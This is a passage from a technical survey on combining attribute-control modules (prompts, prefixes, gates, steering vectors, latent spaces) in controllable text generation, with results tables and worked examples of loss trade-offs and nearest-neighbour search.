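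The gain was correspondingly modest. On Yelp reviews, with two sentiments and three cuisines, average success rose from 76.2% with plain concatenation to 78.8% with both changes. Cuisine success rose from 64.5% to 70.1%, while sentiment success fell by 0.3 points.

With the mask and the new numbering, the results were also identical whichever order the prompts came in. With plain concatenation, the prompt nearer the text had more influence. When Yang and colleagues requested negative reviews of American food, moving the "negative" prompt nearer the text raised sentiment success from 76.9% to 80.1% and lowered cuisine success from 59.9% to 56.5%. Order doesn't affect Qian and colleagues' method either, because their prefixes are ready-made keys and values, to which GPT-2 adds no position information, and a weighted sum is the same in any order.

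To get the prompts to work together, Yang and colleagues also trained a connector, another 128 vectors placed between the two prompts and the text. Each training sentence is labelled for only one attribute, so a classifier predicts the label for the other. For example, if a sentence is labelled "Mexican", a sentiment classifier might predict "positive". The "Mexican" prompt, the "positive" prompt and the connector then go in front of the sentence, in that order. Training updates only the connector, using the usual next-token loss.

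This raised average success to 87.2%. Sentiment reached 93.0% and cuisine 81.3%, compared with 93.8% and 83.9% for prompts used one at a time, so control fell only slightly as measured by the classifiers. An alternative connector, trained with a blend of prompts weighted by the classifier's probabilities, did worse at 84.0%, perhaps because a blended prompt is too different from the prompts used at generation. Human raters found a larger loss. On a five-point scale for how richly a text expressed the requested attributes, they gave single prompts 3.04 and connected pairs 2.37.

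Yelp is a friendly setting, because the sentiment data and the cuisine data are both restaurant reviews. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with sentiment from film reviews and topics from AG News:

| Method | Sentiment | News topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concatenation | 74.4% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Mask and new positions | 68.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained connector | 63.7% | 59.2% | 61.4% |

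Here the connector was no better than the mask and positions alone, though it did make the text more grammatical. The guessed labels are a likely cause. A news classifier has to label every film review as world, sports, business or technology news, so the connector trains on many meaningless labels. This is discouraging because the datasets for different attributes are usually separate and come from different domains.

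### A trained "and" for larger models

A connector doesn't need guessed labels if its training texts really have both properties. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model write such texts, then tested the result on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Each of their modules is a single trained vector that represents one requested behaviour, such as "answer in French" or "use 10 to 50 words", and is placed after the user's question. Training uses two copies of the same fixed model. One copy receives the written instruction and the other receives the vector, which is adjusted until the second copy's next-token probabilities match the first's. The researchers then freeze these vectors and use pairs of instructions to train an "and" vector, which goes between two behaviour vectors.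 A penalty keeps the "and" vector at right angles to the behaviour vectors so that it doesn't become a copy of one of them.

The measure is joint success, averaged over all orders of the vectors. A program can check length, language and formatting directly, so the scores don't depend on a classifier. The table gives results on Qwen3-8B for behaviours used in training "and". The order effect is the largest difference in success between any two orders, averaged over the combinations.

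| How the behaviours are joined | Two behaviours | Three behaviours | Order effect, two | Order effect, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors side by side | 81.3% | 59.6% | 25.3 | 55.8 |
| The ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 68.8% | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| Trained "and" | 90.9% | 83.1% | 5.3 | 25.5 |
| Written instructions only | 90.7% | 83.7% | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 92.2% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 15.2 |

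The trained "and" improved results far more than the ordinary word did, so it must have learned something that the word's embedding doesn't contain. Although it was trained only on pairs of behaviours, it still added more than 23 points when three were combined. For these behaviours, though, the vectors did no better than written instructions.

Order still mattered a great deal with three behaviours. The method has no equivalent of Tailor's mask, so a later vector attends to the earlier ones, and its keys and values depend on them. None of the 15 behaviours was a sentiment or a topic. Writing in French and writing fewer than 50 words don't favour conflicting vocabulary the way "positive" and "business" can, so the results may not carry over to attributes that do.

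Positions also cause problems in current models, many of which use rotary encoding. This rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, so a stored key carries its old position with it. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that concatenating two separately computed sets of keys and values fails because both start at position 0, so it computes the second set with the first already in place. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) instead rotates the stored keys to their new positions. The model's next-token scores then closely matched those from recomputing everything, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.999 (1 means exactly the same direction).

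Both of these give the joined pieces different positions, whereas Tailor gives its prompts the same positions. This is probably because the stored pieces come from ordinary text, which a model can read at any position, while a trained prompt has worked only at the positions it had in training.

### Gates that limit each module's contribution

Huang and colleagues based Prompt Gating on their interference bound. The method adds most of its trained vectors outside the attention step and limits their size.

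It starts like prompt-tuning, with 100 trained vectors per attribute at the input of BART-large, next to a written description such as "This is a positive review." In each encoder layer it then adds further trained vectors after the attention step. Let $A_i$ be the attention output at the positions of module $i$. The layer replaces it with

$$\tilde A_i=\sigma(G_i)\odot(A_i+P_i),$$

where $P_i$ and $G_i$ are trained, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The squeezed numbers $\sigma(G_i)$ are the gates. If one entry of the attention output is 1, the added vector contributes 3 and the gate is 0.25, the result is 1. The attention output at the positions of the text itself passes through unchanged.

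This moves the added vectors out of attention for only one layer. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the gated states, so two modules still interact in its softmax. The gates stop a module's states from growing freely as they pass through the layers. In the trained modules, gates tended to be smaller in layers where the added vectors were larger.

Each module trains alone on data for one aspect, and joining them is plain concatenation. Huang and colleagues compared the result with other methods on Yelp, running Tailor with its mask and positions but without its connector:

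| Method | Average success, one attribute at a time | Average success, two at once | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | 81.6% | 58.3% | 23.3 |
| Joint system of Gu and colleagues | 88.3% | 72.2% | 16.1 |
| Tailor without connector | 83.7% | 74.7% | 9.0 |
| Prompt Gating | 89.4% | 79.9% | 9.5 |

Prompt Gating had the highest success with two attributes, and its perplexity stayed at about 22. It beat Tailor by 5.2 points, but only because its modules were 5.7 points better before they were combined. Combining them reduced its success slightly more than Tailor's, though less than half as much as prefix-tuning's.

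The ablations show that the details matter a lot:

| Version | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.8% | 75.0% | 21.8 |
| Without the written description | 83.6% | 71.9% | 22.0 |
| Gates not normalised | 76.5% | 61.0% | 27.6 |
| Gates after the feedforward network | 56.7% | 32.5% | 36.7 |

In the "not normalised" version, the factor $G_i$ remains but can take any value because $\sigma$ is removed. This lowered the results by 8.3 points on sentiment and 14.0 on topic. Moving the gates to after the feedforward network was much worse, and left topic control at the level of guessing among three cuisines. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gates belong directly after the step in which the modules interact. These tests cover only the two-attribute task, so they can't show whether the gates reduce interference or improve the individual modules. A version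 that was already poor at controlling one attribute would produce the same figures.

Experiments on translation give better evidence that gating itself reduces the loss. When Huang and colleagues controlled keywords and tense together, Prompt Gating's score fell 1.4 points to 85.5%, while prompt-tuning's fell 5.2 points. BLEU fell by only 0.3.

With more aspects, the cost was uneven:

| Aspects controlled | Sentiment | Topic | Tense | Keywords | Average |
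|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 84.8% | 75.0% | – | – | 79.9% |
| Three | 76.9% | 62.7% | 62.2% | – | 67.3% |
| Four | 75.3% | 62.5% | 60.1% | 54.5% | 63.1% |

Adding tense lowered the sentiment score by 7.9 points and the topic score by 12.3, while adding keywords lowered no score by more than 2.2. Interference seems to depend more on which modules are combined than on how many there are. If it simply grew with the number of modules, the fourth, keywords, should have lowered the scores about as much as the third, tense. A keyword may be easier to fit in than a tense, which affects every verb. Perplexity stayed between 20 and 22 throughout, so the text remained fluent even when the attribute scores fell.

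### Cancelling what a dataset has in common

The mask, connector and gates all act on modules that have already learned the peculiarities of their training data. In *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) target those peculiarities. They use the term "implicit attribute" for an unlabelled property that runs through a dataset. For example, a topic classifier put up to 98% of IMDb's film reviews under science and technology, presumably because none of the four news topics covers film and this was the closest.

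To measure how much of this a prefix picks up, Ma and colleagues trained ordinary sentiment prefixes on IMDb. The classifier put 90.6% of the resulting texts under science and technology, while only 71.9% had the requested sentiment. Their explanation is that once the text starts to resemble a film review, the words that usually follow in film reviews become more likely, including those with the wrong sentiment.

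The remedy needs two prefixes. A specific prefix trains on the positive reviews only, and a general prefix trains on all of IMDb, positive and negative. At each step the program runs the model once with each prefix and combines the two sets of token scores:

$$z=\alpha\,z_{\text{specific}}-(\alpha-1)\,z_{\text{general}}=z_{\text{general}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{specific}}-z_{\text{general}}).$$

The strength $\alpha$ is set by hand. With $\alpha=2$, if "wonderful" scores 3 with the specific prefix and 2 with the general one, its combined score is 4. If "dull" scores 1 with the specific prefix and 2 with the general one, its combined score is 0. If "film" scores 5 with both, its combined score is also 5.

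The second form of the equation shows that this mostly amplifies the labelled attribute, although Ma and colleagues describe it as suppressing the implicit one. "Film" becomes less likely only relative to words like "wonderful". The measurements are consistent with this reading. Success on sentiment rose from 71.9% to 80.3%, while the share of texts classed as science and technology fell only from 90.6% to 84.8%, compared with about 77% for GPT-2 with no prefix.

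The general prefix is still essential. When the researchers subtracted the scores of plain GPT-2 instead, success on sentiment dropped to 67.9%, below that of an ordinary prefix. Plain GPT-2 is not especially likely to write about films. If it gives "film" a score of 2, the combined score becomes 8, and the method amplifies the word it was supposed to hold back. *PREADD* (2023) similarly multiplies the difference between the model's predictions with and without a written prompt. The unprompted model is a sensible baseline there because no training set has influenced the prompt.

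Subtraction can also raise the scores of implausible tokens. For example, a token that scores −5 with the specific prefix and −9 with the general one ends up at −1. So before subtracting, the program keeps only the most probable tokens under the specific prefix.

The method combines well with contrastive training. When its specific prefixes were trained with Qian and colleagues' contrastive loss, success on sentiment reached 89.0%, compared with 78.7% for contrastive prefixes alone.

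To control several attributes, the program computes a combined score $z$ for each attribute and adds the scores before the softmax. Each prefix runs through the model separately, so the prefixes can't take attention from each other or disturb each other's later layers. They can still favor different next tokens. Adding full sets of scores can also widen the gaps between tokens. If three attributes each score one token 1 higher than another, the sum scores it 3 higher, and the odds rise from about 3 to 1 to about 20 to 1. This should make the text more predictable.

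Ma and colleagues tested topic, sentiment and non-toxicity together on GPT-2 medium:

| Method | Topic | Sentiment | Non-toxic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefixes, concatenated | 70.7% | 68.0% | 92.3% | 77.0% |
| Contrastive prefixes, semi-supervised | 76.9% | 74.4% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| Focused Prefix Tuning | 88.0% | 77.8% | 93.7% | 86.5% |
| Joint system of Gu and colleagues | 84.7% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 87.0% |

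On average, Focused Prefix Tuning's separately trained prefixes came within half a point of the joint system, which searches for an intersection of the attributes. But they were nearly 8 points worse on sentiment, so at most 77.8% of their texts can have every attribute right, compared with at most 84.7% for the joint system. The comparison leaves out perplexity, so it doesn't show whether adding up the scores made the text less fluent.

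This method slows generation. Controlling one attribute takes two runs of the model per token, and controlling three takes six. With one attribute, generating a sample took 2.5 seconds instead of 1.3.

### Easy extension against good cooperation

The methods differ most in what it takes to add another aspect, such as tense, to a system that already controls sentiment and topic.

| Method | Training for a new aspect | Extra work at generation |
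|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prefixes, concatenated | Its own prefixes | Very little |
| Contrastive prefixes, semi-supervised | The encoder and all prefixes again | Very little |
| Tailor with connector | Its own prompts, a classifier, and the connector again | Very little |
| Prompt Gating | Its own modules | Very little |
| Focused Prefix Tuning | Its own prefixes and one general prefix | Two more runs of the model per token |

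Adding a new attribute to an existing aspect, such as "neutral" to sentiment, takes just one more module with Prompt Gating. With contrastive prefixes, all the sentiment prefixes would need retraining to learn the new opposition. Focused Prefix Tuning would need a new general prefix, since the old one wasn't trained on neutral text.

Within a single method, versions that are harder to extend tend to control attributes better. The semi-supervised prefixes beat the concatenated ones, and Tailor did better on restaurant reviews with its connector than without it. This pattern doesn't hold across methods. Prompt Gating, which trains its modules separately, beat the joint system of Gu and colleagues by 7.7 points on Yelp. But that joint system is never trained on a text labelled for both attributes, so its score is a poor guide to what truly joint training could achieve.

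Cartridges, the document prefixes from the previous section, give a better idea of how much joint training a module needs. Hardalov and colleagues loaded other cartridges alongside the relevant one in only a quarter of the training examples. With all 20 cartridges loaded, accuracy was 77.8% after training with up to 20 active, but 56.4% after training with up to 10, even though the cartridges from both runs worked equally well alone. Joint training had to include roughly as many modules as would later be used together.

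Radevski and colleagues also trained a version of the "and" vector on triples of behaviours as well as pairs. On Qwen3-8B this raised success with three behaviours from 83.1% to 85.9%, but on the 14-billion-parameter model it made no real difference (90.4% before and 89.7% after). The behaviour vectors stay frozen while the "and" vector is trained, so adding a new behaviour requires training only its own vector. On Qwen3-8B, the same "and" vector also raised success from 62.1% to 76.9% on pairs of behaviours that were not in its training data.

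## Learning one space for all attributes, and how its training objectives conflict

The methods so far use a separate module for each attribute and then have to make the modules work together. Gu and colleagues instead give the model a single prefix for the whole request. A small network computes this prefix from one point in a latent space. Each point is a vector that represents a sentence, and a decoder can turn it back into text. Because the softmax includes only one prefix, no other prefix can draw attention away from it. The difficulty is now in training, where three objectives have to shape the same space.

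### From a sentence to a vector and back

The system is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The encoder starts out as BERT-base, a language model that produces a vector for each token of a sentence. Averaging these vectors gives one latent vector of 768 numbers. A small feedforward network expands it into a prefix of 20 keys and 20 values for each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, about 983,000 numbers in total. GPT-2 then rebuilds the original sentence from this prefix. Training adjusts only the encoder, the small network and a few classifiers, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed.

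One encoder maps film reviews, news stories and online comments to points in the same space. If a region of that space contains both positive sentences and business sentences, a point from it should produce a positive text about business. The prefix stays the same length however many attributes the user requests, whereas the concatenated contrastive prefixes in the same tests needed ten vectors per aspect.

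### The three losses

Write $u_i$ for the latent vector of sentence $X_i$. The reconstruction loss is the usual next-token loss, computed with the sentence's own prefix in front:

$$\mathcal L_R=-\sum_i\log p\bigl(X_i\mid \mathrm{MLP}(u_i+\lambda\varepsilon_i)\bigr).$$

MLP is the small network, $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and $\lambda=0.001$ sets the size of the noise. The noise makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in the latent vector, which helps because generation later uses points that no training sentence produced. At each token GPT-2 also conditions on the true preceding words, so the vector only has to supply information that those words don't contain. After "The acting was", the vector can make "dreadful" more likely than "superb".

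The classification loss separates the attributes within an aspect:

$$\mathcal L_C=-\sum_t\sum_{i\in I_t}\log p_t(a_i\mid u_i).$$

Here $I_t$ is the dataset for aspect $t$, $a_i$ is the sentence's label, and $p_t$ is a small classifier whose only input is the latent vector. This loss trains the encoder to place positive and negative reviews where the classifier can tell them apart. But the sentiment classifier trains only on film reviews and the topic classifier only on news, so the loss doesn't encourage the encoder to place a cheerful business story near the positive reviews. The encoder could still lower the loss while placing all the reviews in one region of the space and all the news in another.

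The aspect gap loss discourages that by adding up the distances between the centers of the datasets:

$$\mathcal L_G=\sum_{s<t}\lVert c_s-c_t\rVert,\qquad c_t=\frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{i\in I_t}u_i.$$

Computing exact centers would require re-encoding all 30,000 training sentences after every update. The system instead averages the vectors in the current batch and compares this average with the most recent centers it has stored for the other aspects. Larger batches make the average more accurate, and Gu and colleagues used batches of 128 sentences.

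Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three, with $w_1=0.5$ for reconstruction, $w_2=0.2$ for classification and $w_3=0.3$ for the gap.

### Why the gap loss works against reconstruction

Film reviews and news stories differ in vocabulary, style and subject as well as in the attributes under control. A latent vector that indicates which kind of text is coming helps GPT-2 predict almost every word, so the reconstruction loss is lower when the datasets stay apart, while the gap loss penalizes the distance between them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the two losses conflict when the datasets differ too much in meaning, and that it may then be hard to find a reliable intersection, the region whose points have all the desired attributes.

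An invented case with a single adjustable number shows the trade-off. Let $d$ be the distance between two centers, and suppose that reconstruction works best at $d=2$ and gets worse with the square of the deviation. Training then minimizes

$$w_1(d-2)^2+w_3d.$$

The derivative is $2w_1(d-2)+w_3$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d=2-\frac{w_3}{2w_1}.$$

| $w_3/w_1$ | Distance between centers | Reconstruction penalty $(d-2)^2$ |
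|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 4 |

The ratio of 0.6 corresponds to the weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The real losses have different scales, so the distance of 1.7 has no meaning outside this example. The centers merge completely once the ratio reaches 4, because the gap loss is a plain distance and its pull doesn't weaken as they get closer. With a squared distance, the best $d$ would be $2w_1/(w_1+w_3)$, which never reaches zero.

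The datasets can remain distinguishable even when their centers coincide. If the film reviews lie at −1 and +1 and the news stories at 0, both datasets have their center at 0, but a decoder can still tell them apart. So the encoder can partly satisfy both losses by recording the kind of text in how the points spread out. The finished system evidently kept some of this information. In one sample, it was asked for a negative text about world affairs and produced a complaint about a plotless film with Robert Kennedy and George Bush in it.

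Gu and colleagues also say reconstruction should preferably not converge too well, because the aim is to recover attributes, not exact wording. A vector that encoded every detail of a film review would carry the film's actors and plot into the new text.

Much more accurate autoencoders now exist, and they illustrate the problem. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) tests reconstruction on texts of up to 4,000 characters and also decodes points halfway between two sentences. In one example, the first sentence described a tabby cat on a windowsill beside a cup of tea and a novel, and the second described a golden retriever beside coffee and a newspaper. The midpoint decoded to a fluent sentence about a "golden cat" beside coffee and a novel. It mixes details from both originals, whereas attribute control needs to keep the attributes and drop such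 details.

*Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025), a survey of text autoencoders, notes more generally that controlling text by moving through a latent space relies on strong assumptions. One is linearity, which means that the same step changes the text in the same way wherever it starts. Another is disentanglement, which means that each property can change without affecting the others.

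### Training without one of the losses

Gu and colleagues trained two further versions of the system, leaving out one loss each time:

| Losses used | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Average | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% | 28.4 | 49.5% |
| Without gap loss | 71.6% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 80.9% | 71.5 | 58.9% |
| Without classification loss | 49.1% | 41.7% | 96.0% | 62.3% | 473.0 | 37.0% |

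The gap loss can make reconstruction harder in training and still improve the text that the system generates. Leaving it out more than doubled perplexity, which was measured on new texts decoded from points between the datasets rather than on reconstructed training sentences. When the datasets lie far apart, those points are in sparse regions where the decoder has had little training.

The space collapsed without the classification loss. The system succeeded on 95.4% of requests for negative text but only 5.6% of requests for positive text. These rates add up to about 100%, as they would if the system ignored the requested sentiment. For topics, it succeeded on 97.7% of requests for science and technology and at most 39% for any other topic.

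Gu and colleagues explain that the system had to rebuild different sentences from similar vectors, which made training oscillate, and that it could hardly generate a complete text afterwards. The gap loss probably contributed, because moving every sentence to nearly the same point is an easy way to bring all the centers together, and without the classification loss only reconstruction counteracts that. Training a version with reconstruction alone would test this explanation, but they don't report one.

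The non-toxicity score rose in both versions, although neither change was meant to improve it. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the sentiment and topic data being mostly non-toxic, so a system that struggles with those aspects satisfies the easier one, non-toxicity, instead. Their detailed results fit this explanation fairly well. Without the gap loss, non-toxicity rose from 85.7% to 93.8% when the request was for negative text, but only from 95.8% to 96.8% when it was for positive text. Success at producing negative text also fell from 85.3% to 66.6%. The system presumably wrote fewer insults because it wrote fewer negative texts, so much of the gain looks like a side effect of losing control over sentiment.

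The gap loss may also add some toxicity. Half of the online comments in the training data are toxic, so pulling the center of that dataset toward the film reviews could place insults among the negative reviews. The 96.0% for the version without the classification loss is even less meaningful, because garbled text rarely contains a recognizable insult.

### Conflicting gradients

In the example with one distance, anything that helps one loss hurts the other. The real encoder has about 110 million weights, so there may be changes that help both. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights $\theta$ a small step $\alpha$ against it. *Recon* (2023) works out how a step for one loss affects another. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the two gradients,

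$$\mathcal L_j(\theta-\alpha g_i)-\mathcal L_j(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,g_i\cdot g_j .$$

When the dot product is negative, so is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and the step that lowers $\mathcal L_i$ raises $\mathcal L_j$. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call such gradients conflicting in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*.

For example, a model with two weights might have the gradient $g_R=(3,0)$ for its reconstruction loss and $g_G=(-1,1)$ for its gap loss. Their dot product is −3 and their cosine is about −0.71. Adding them gives $(2,1)$, and a step against this sum lowers the reconstruction loss. But $(2,1)\cdot(-1,1)=-1$, so the same step raises the gap loss.

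One remedy is to reweight the losses. Doubling the gap loss makes the summed gradient $(1,2)$, which has a positive dot product with both gradients, so both losses fall. Any factor between 1.5 and 3 works here, but a factor of 4 raises the reconstruction loss.

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is projection, in a method they call PCGrad. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

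$$g_R'=g_R-\frac{g_R\cdot g_G}{\lVert g_G\rVert^2}\,g_G=(1.5,\,1.5),\qquad g_G'=g_G-\frac{g_G\cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\,g_R=(0,\,1).$$

The sum is $(1.5,2.5)$, which lowers both losses without anyone having to choose a factor.

Projection fails when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because it removes both entirely. In the one-number example, this happens everywhere between $d=0$ and $d=2$. Reconstruction pushes the centers apart and the gap loss pulls them together, so projection would leave $d$ wherever it started. Weighting the losses at least settles the trade-off at a chosen point. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step, their method reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect random variation between batches to make exact opposition rare in practice.

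### Do the remedies help?

Even when two gradients have a negative cosine, a small enough step against their sum still lowers the total loss. Yu and colleagues argue that the damage comes when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A full step then lowers the dominant loss less than estimated from the gradient, and raises the other loss more. In their tests, projection improved results by more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning, where a model learns several tasks by trial and error.

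Later work is less favorable. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their presence or absence didn't correlate well with performance. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) reviews studies in which carefully tuned fixed weights matched specialized optimizers or outperformed some of them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes another way of handling conflict, questions whether removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient is always right, because PCGrad works well only when it makes its projections in random order.

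Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoScale* that fixed weights change the lengths of the gradients but not the angles between them. The choice of weights still mattered a great deal in their experiments on street scenes. A shared network did 10.6% worse on average than separate networks for each task when the weights were equal, but 1.4% better with the best weights from 20 trials. With GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training, it did 12.1% worse. Good weights tended to make the gradients similar in size, so unequal sizes may have been a bigger problem than opposing directions.

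Those experiments used images. The closest evidence from language models comes from fine-tuning a whole model for several goals. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, using nine existing ways of combining the goals. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, and at 35.9% when trained for all three goals with equal weights. Eight of the nine methods traded accuracy for brevity and clarity, and the model trained with the ninth failed to learn the task. But the cosines between the goals' gradients stayed mostly at or above zero. This interference therefore can't come mainly from opposed gradients, and projection would have had little to remove.

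They explain that a goal improves when answers that score well on it also tend to score well on the combined measure. Easy goals can dominate that measure, so that a harder one lags. They therefore raise a goal's weight when its scores become too weakly associated with the combined measure. At the strongest setting, this raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Interference also depends on the model. On Qwen3-1.7B, equal fixed weights caused interference, but seven of the other eight existing methods improved all three goals, so adaptive methods can help.

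The evidence for adjusting the gradients directly is more favorable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted conflict-averse gradient descent, which looks for an update that reduces the least-improved loss while staying close to the average gradient. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods in summarization and safety training, on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

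Such methods usually need a separate gradient for each loss, which *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes as too computationally demanding for large language models. This is less of a problem for the autoencoder, because its classification and gap losses depend only on the encoder and need no pass through GPT-2.

None of this shows that projection would help in a latent space of attributes. Gu and colleagues tuned the size of the noise but left the loss weights at their initial settings, and they don't report the angles between the gradients. The results above suggest trying several values of $w_3$ before any more elaborate method.

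### Vectors that pass the classifier but fail as text

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) shows that generating text by classifier inversion can fail completely. This method adjusts a latent vector until the classifiers trained with the classification loss assign it every requested attribute, such as "positive" and "business", and then decodes the vector.

They trained a system much like an autoencoder, with 32 numbers in its latent vector for each aspect and a classifier for each group of 32. A small network, the injector, turns the vector into changes to the language model's activations, usually by rescaling and shifting them at every layer. The language model also has a trained low-rank update. For inversion, the program takes 50 gradient steps on the vector to minimize

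$$\sum_a \mathrm{CE}(W_a z_a,\,c_a),$$

where $z_a$ is the part of the vector for aspect $a$, $W_a$ is that aspect's classifier, $c_a$ is the requested attribute, and CE is the cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as $\mathcal L_C$.

The inversion succeeded by the classifiers' measure, but the generated text matched the target attributes only about as often as guessing would. On restaurant reviews labelled for sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, average success on four models was between 41.5% and 46.9%, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. One text did little more than repeat the words "class", "kids" and "special". A language model acting as judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review. Longer optimization didn't help. Success stayed within five percentage points of chance for all nine combinations of step size and step count tested on GPT-2, and for the three of those combinations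 also tested on Llama-3.2-1B.

The failure occurs because the classifier's confidence keeps rising as the vector moves farther in the "positive" direction. Confidence might rise from 88% at a score of 2 to 99.8% at a score of 6, even if no real review ever scored above 3. Nothing in the objective keeps the vector within the range the injector was trained on. Bing and Shao measured how far the vectors lay from those of the training reviews, scaled by the normal spread. The distance averaged about 1.0 for vectors of real reviews and 3.3 to 3.7 for inverted ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, the injector's change to the activations was 3.3 times as large as the activations themselves at the first layer and 85 times as large at the last.

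Adding a penalty for leaving the training region brought back part of the control, which supports this diagnosis. The best results came from dropping inversion and training a small network to predict the average latent vector for a given set of labels:

| Source of the latent vector | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama-3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier inversion | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Inversion with a distance penalty | 57.5% | 52.9% |
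| Average vector predicted from the labels | 67.7% | 81.7% |

Averaging helps because it removes details specific to a single sentence. With GPT-2, the vector of one real review with the right labels gave 61.5%, and the average over 256 such reviews gave 68.1%. This supports Gu and colleagues' preference for imperfect reconstruction, because the details needed to reconstruct a sentence are noise when only its attributes matter.

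Broken text can also score well by accident. In a test of sentiment alone on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one classifier scored text from the inverted vectors at 50.0%, which is chance, while another scored it at 91.6% because it tended to label degraded text positive. The text had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text from the vectors of real reviews. In the version without the classification loss, where perplexity reached 473, the near-uniform "negative" and "science and technology" labels may likewise reflect the classifiers' biases more than the text itself.

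Gu and colleagues' full system is less prone to this failure because it averages the latent vectors of real sentences, rather than using its classifiers to choose a point. This keeps the result closer to the region where the decoder was trained.

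## Finding a point that has every attribute

After training, the system still has to turn a request such as "positive, non-toxic, business" into one point in the latent space. An obvious way is to average the centers of the positive, non-toxic and business sentences. Gu and colleagues call this interpolation and argue that it often misses the region where sentences have all three attributes, because it relies on each attribute's sentences forming a fairly symmetric cloud of points.

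### Why the midpoint can miss

Suppose the latent space is a single line. Five sentences with attribute A lie at 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, and five with attribute B lie at 7, 20, 21, 21 and 21. Most of A's sentences are close to 1 and most of B's are close to 21, but A has an outlier at 6 and B has one at 7. The means are 2 and 18, so the midpoint between them is 10. The nearest sentence is 3 away, so a decoder would have been trained on few vectors from that region.

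We now start at 10 and move to the average of the nearest A sentence and the nearest B sentence. These are at 6 and 7, so we move to 6.5, between the two tails. No sentence is at exactly 6.5 either, but one of each kind is 0.5 away. Repeating the step changes nothing, because the nearest sentences are still at 6 and 7.

Gu and colleagues checked whether real attributes are this lopsided by projecting the 768-dimensional latent vectors onto the plane of the two directions in which they varied most. World news had an off-center peak, a long sparse tail and a separate cluster in one corner. Sports overlapped only thinly with either sentiment, and the overlap lay at the edges, away from the midpoint between the attributes' centers.

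Such plots can mislead because they leave out 766 dimensions. For instance, positive and negative reviews seem to overlap when plotted together with two topics, but they form separate groups when plotted without the topics. Changing how the system chooses its point and measuring the resulting text gives better evidence.

### Searching among the nearest sentences

The search algorithm applies the nearest-neighbor step to many starting points at once:

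1. Draw random points in the space, measure each one's distance to the closest sentence with each requested attribute, and keep the 1,000 points with the smallest average distance.
2. For each of these candidates, find the *K* nearest sentences with each requested attribute, and average their vectors.
3. Move the candidate to the weighted average of those averages, then return to step 2, up to 15 times in all.
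4. Keep the ten candidates that lie closest to their neighbors, and pick one at random.

The small network from the previous section then expands the chosen point into a prefix. In symbols, one update of a candidate $h$ is

$$h\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\sum_t\omega_t\,m_t(h)}{\sum_t\omega_t},$$

where $m_t(h)$ is the average of the *K* nearest sentences with the attribute requested for aspect $t$, and $\omega_t$ is that attribute's weight. A negative weight moves the candidate away from an attribute.

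*K* sets how local the search is. On the line above, with equal weights, the search settles at 6.5 for *K* = 1, at 8.75 for *K* = 2 and at 9.5 for *K* = 3. With *K* = 5 it uses every sentence and returns to the midpoint, 10. But a small *K* makes the result depend on very few sentences, so if the sentence at 6 had the wrong label, the search with *K* = 1 would still go to it.

The search needs only one label per sentence. The business stories nearest to positive film reviews are presumably the cheerful ones, even though nobody labeled them for sentiment, so the search can pick out stories that probably have both attributes. This assumes that the encoder places cheerful news near cheerful reviews, which none of the training losses directly requires. It also assumes that distances between 768-dimensional vectors reflect similarity in the attributes, and that the decoder can handle a point between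 nearby sentences.

The weights matter a great deal. For positive, non-toxic business text, Gu and colleagues set the weights of sentiment, topic and non-toxicity to 2:9:1, so the business sentences supply 75% of the final average. The ratio was 2:12:1 for positive world news and 3:1:1 for positive technology news. They chose these ratios by hand, with up to eight trials per weight. In each trial they generated and scored texts, so they seem to have tuned the weights on the same scores they report.

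### How well the search works

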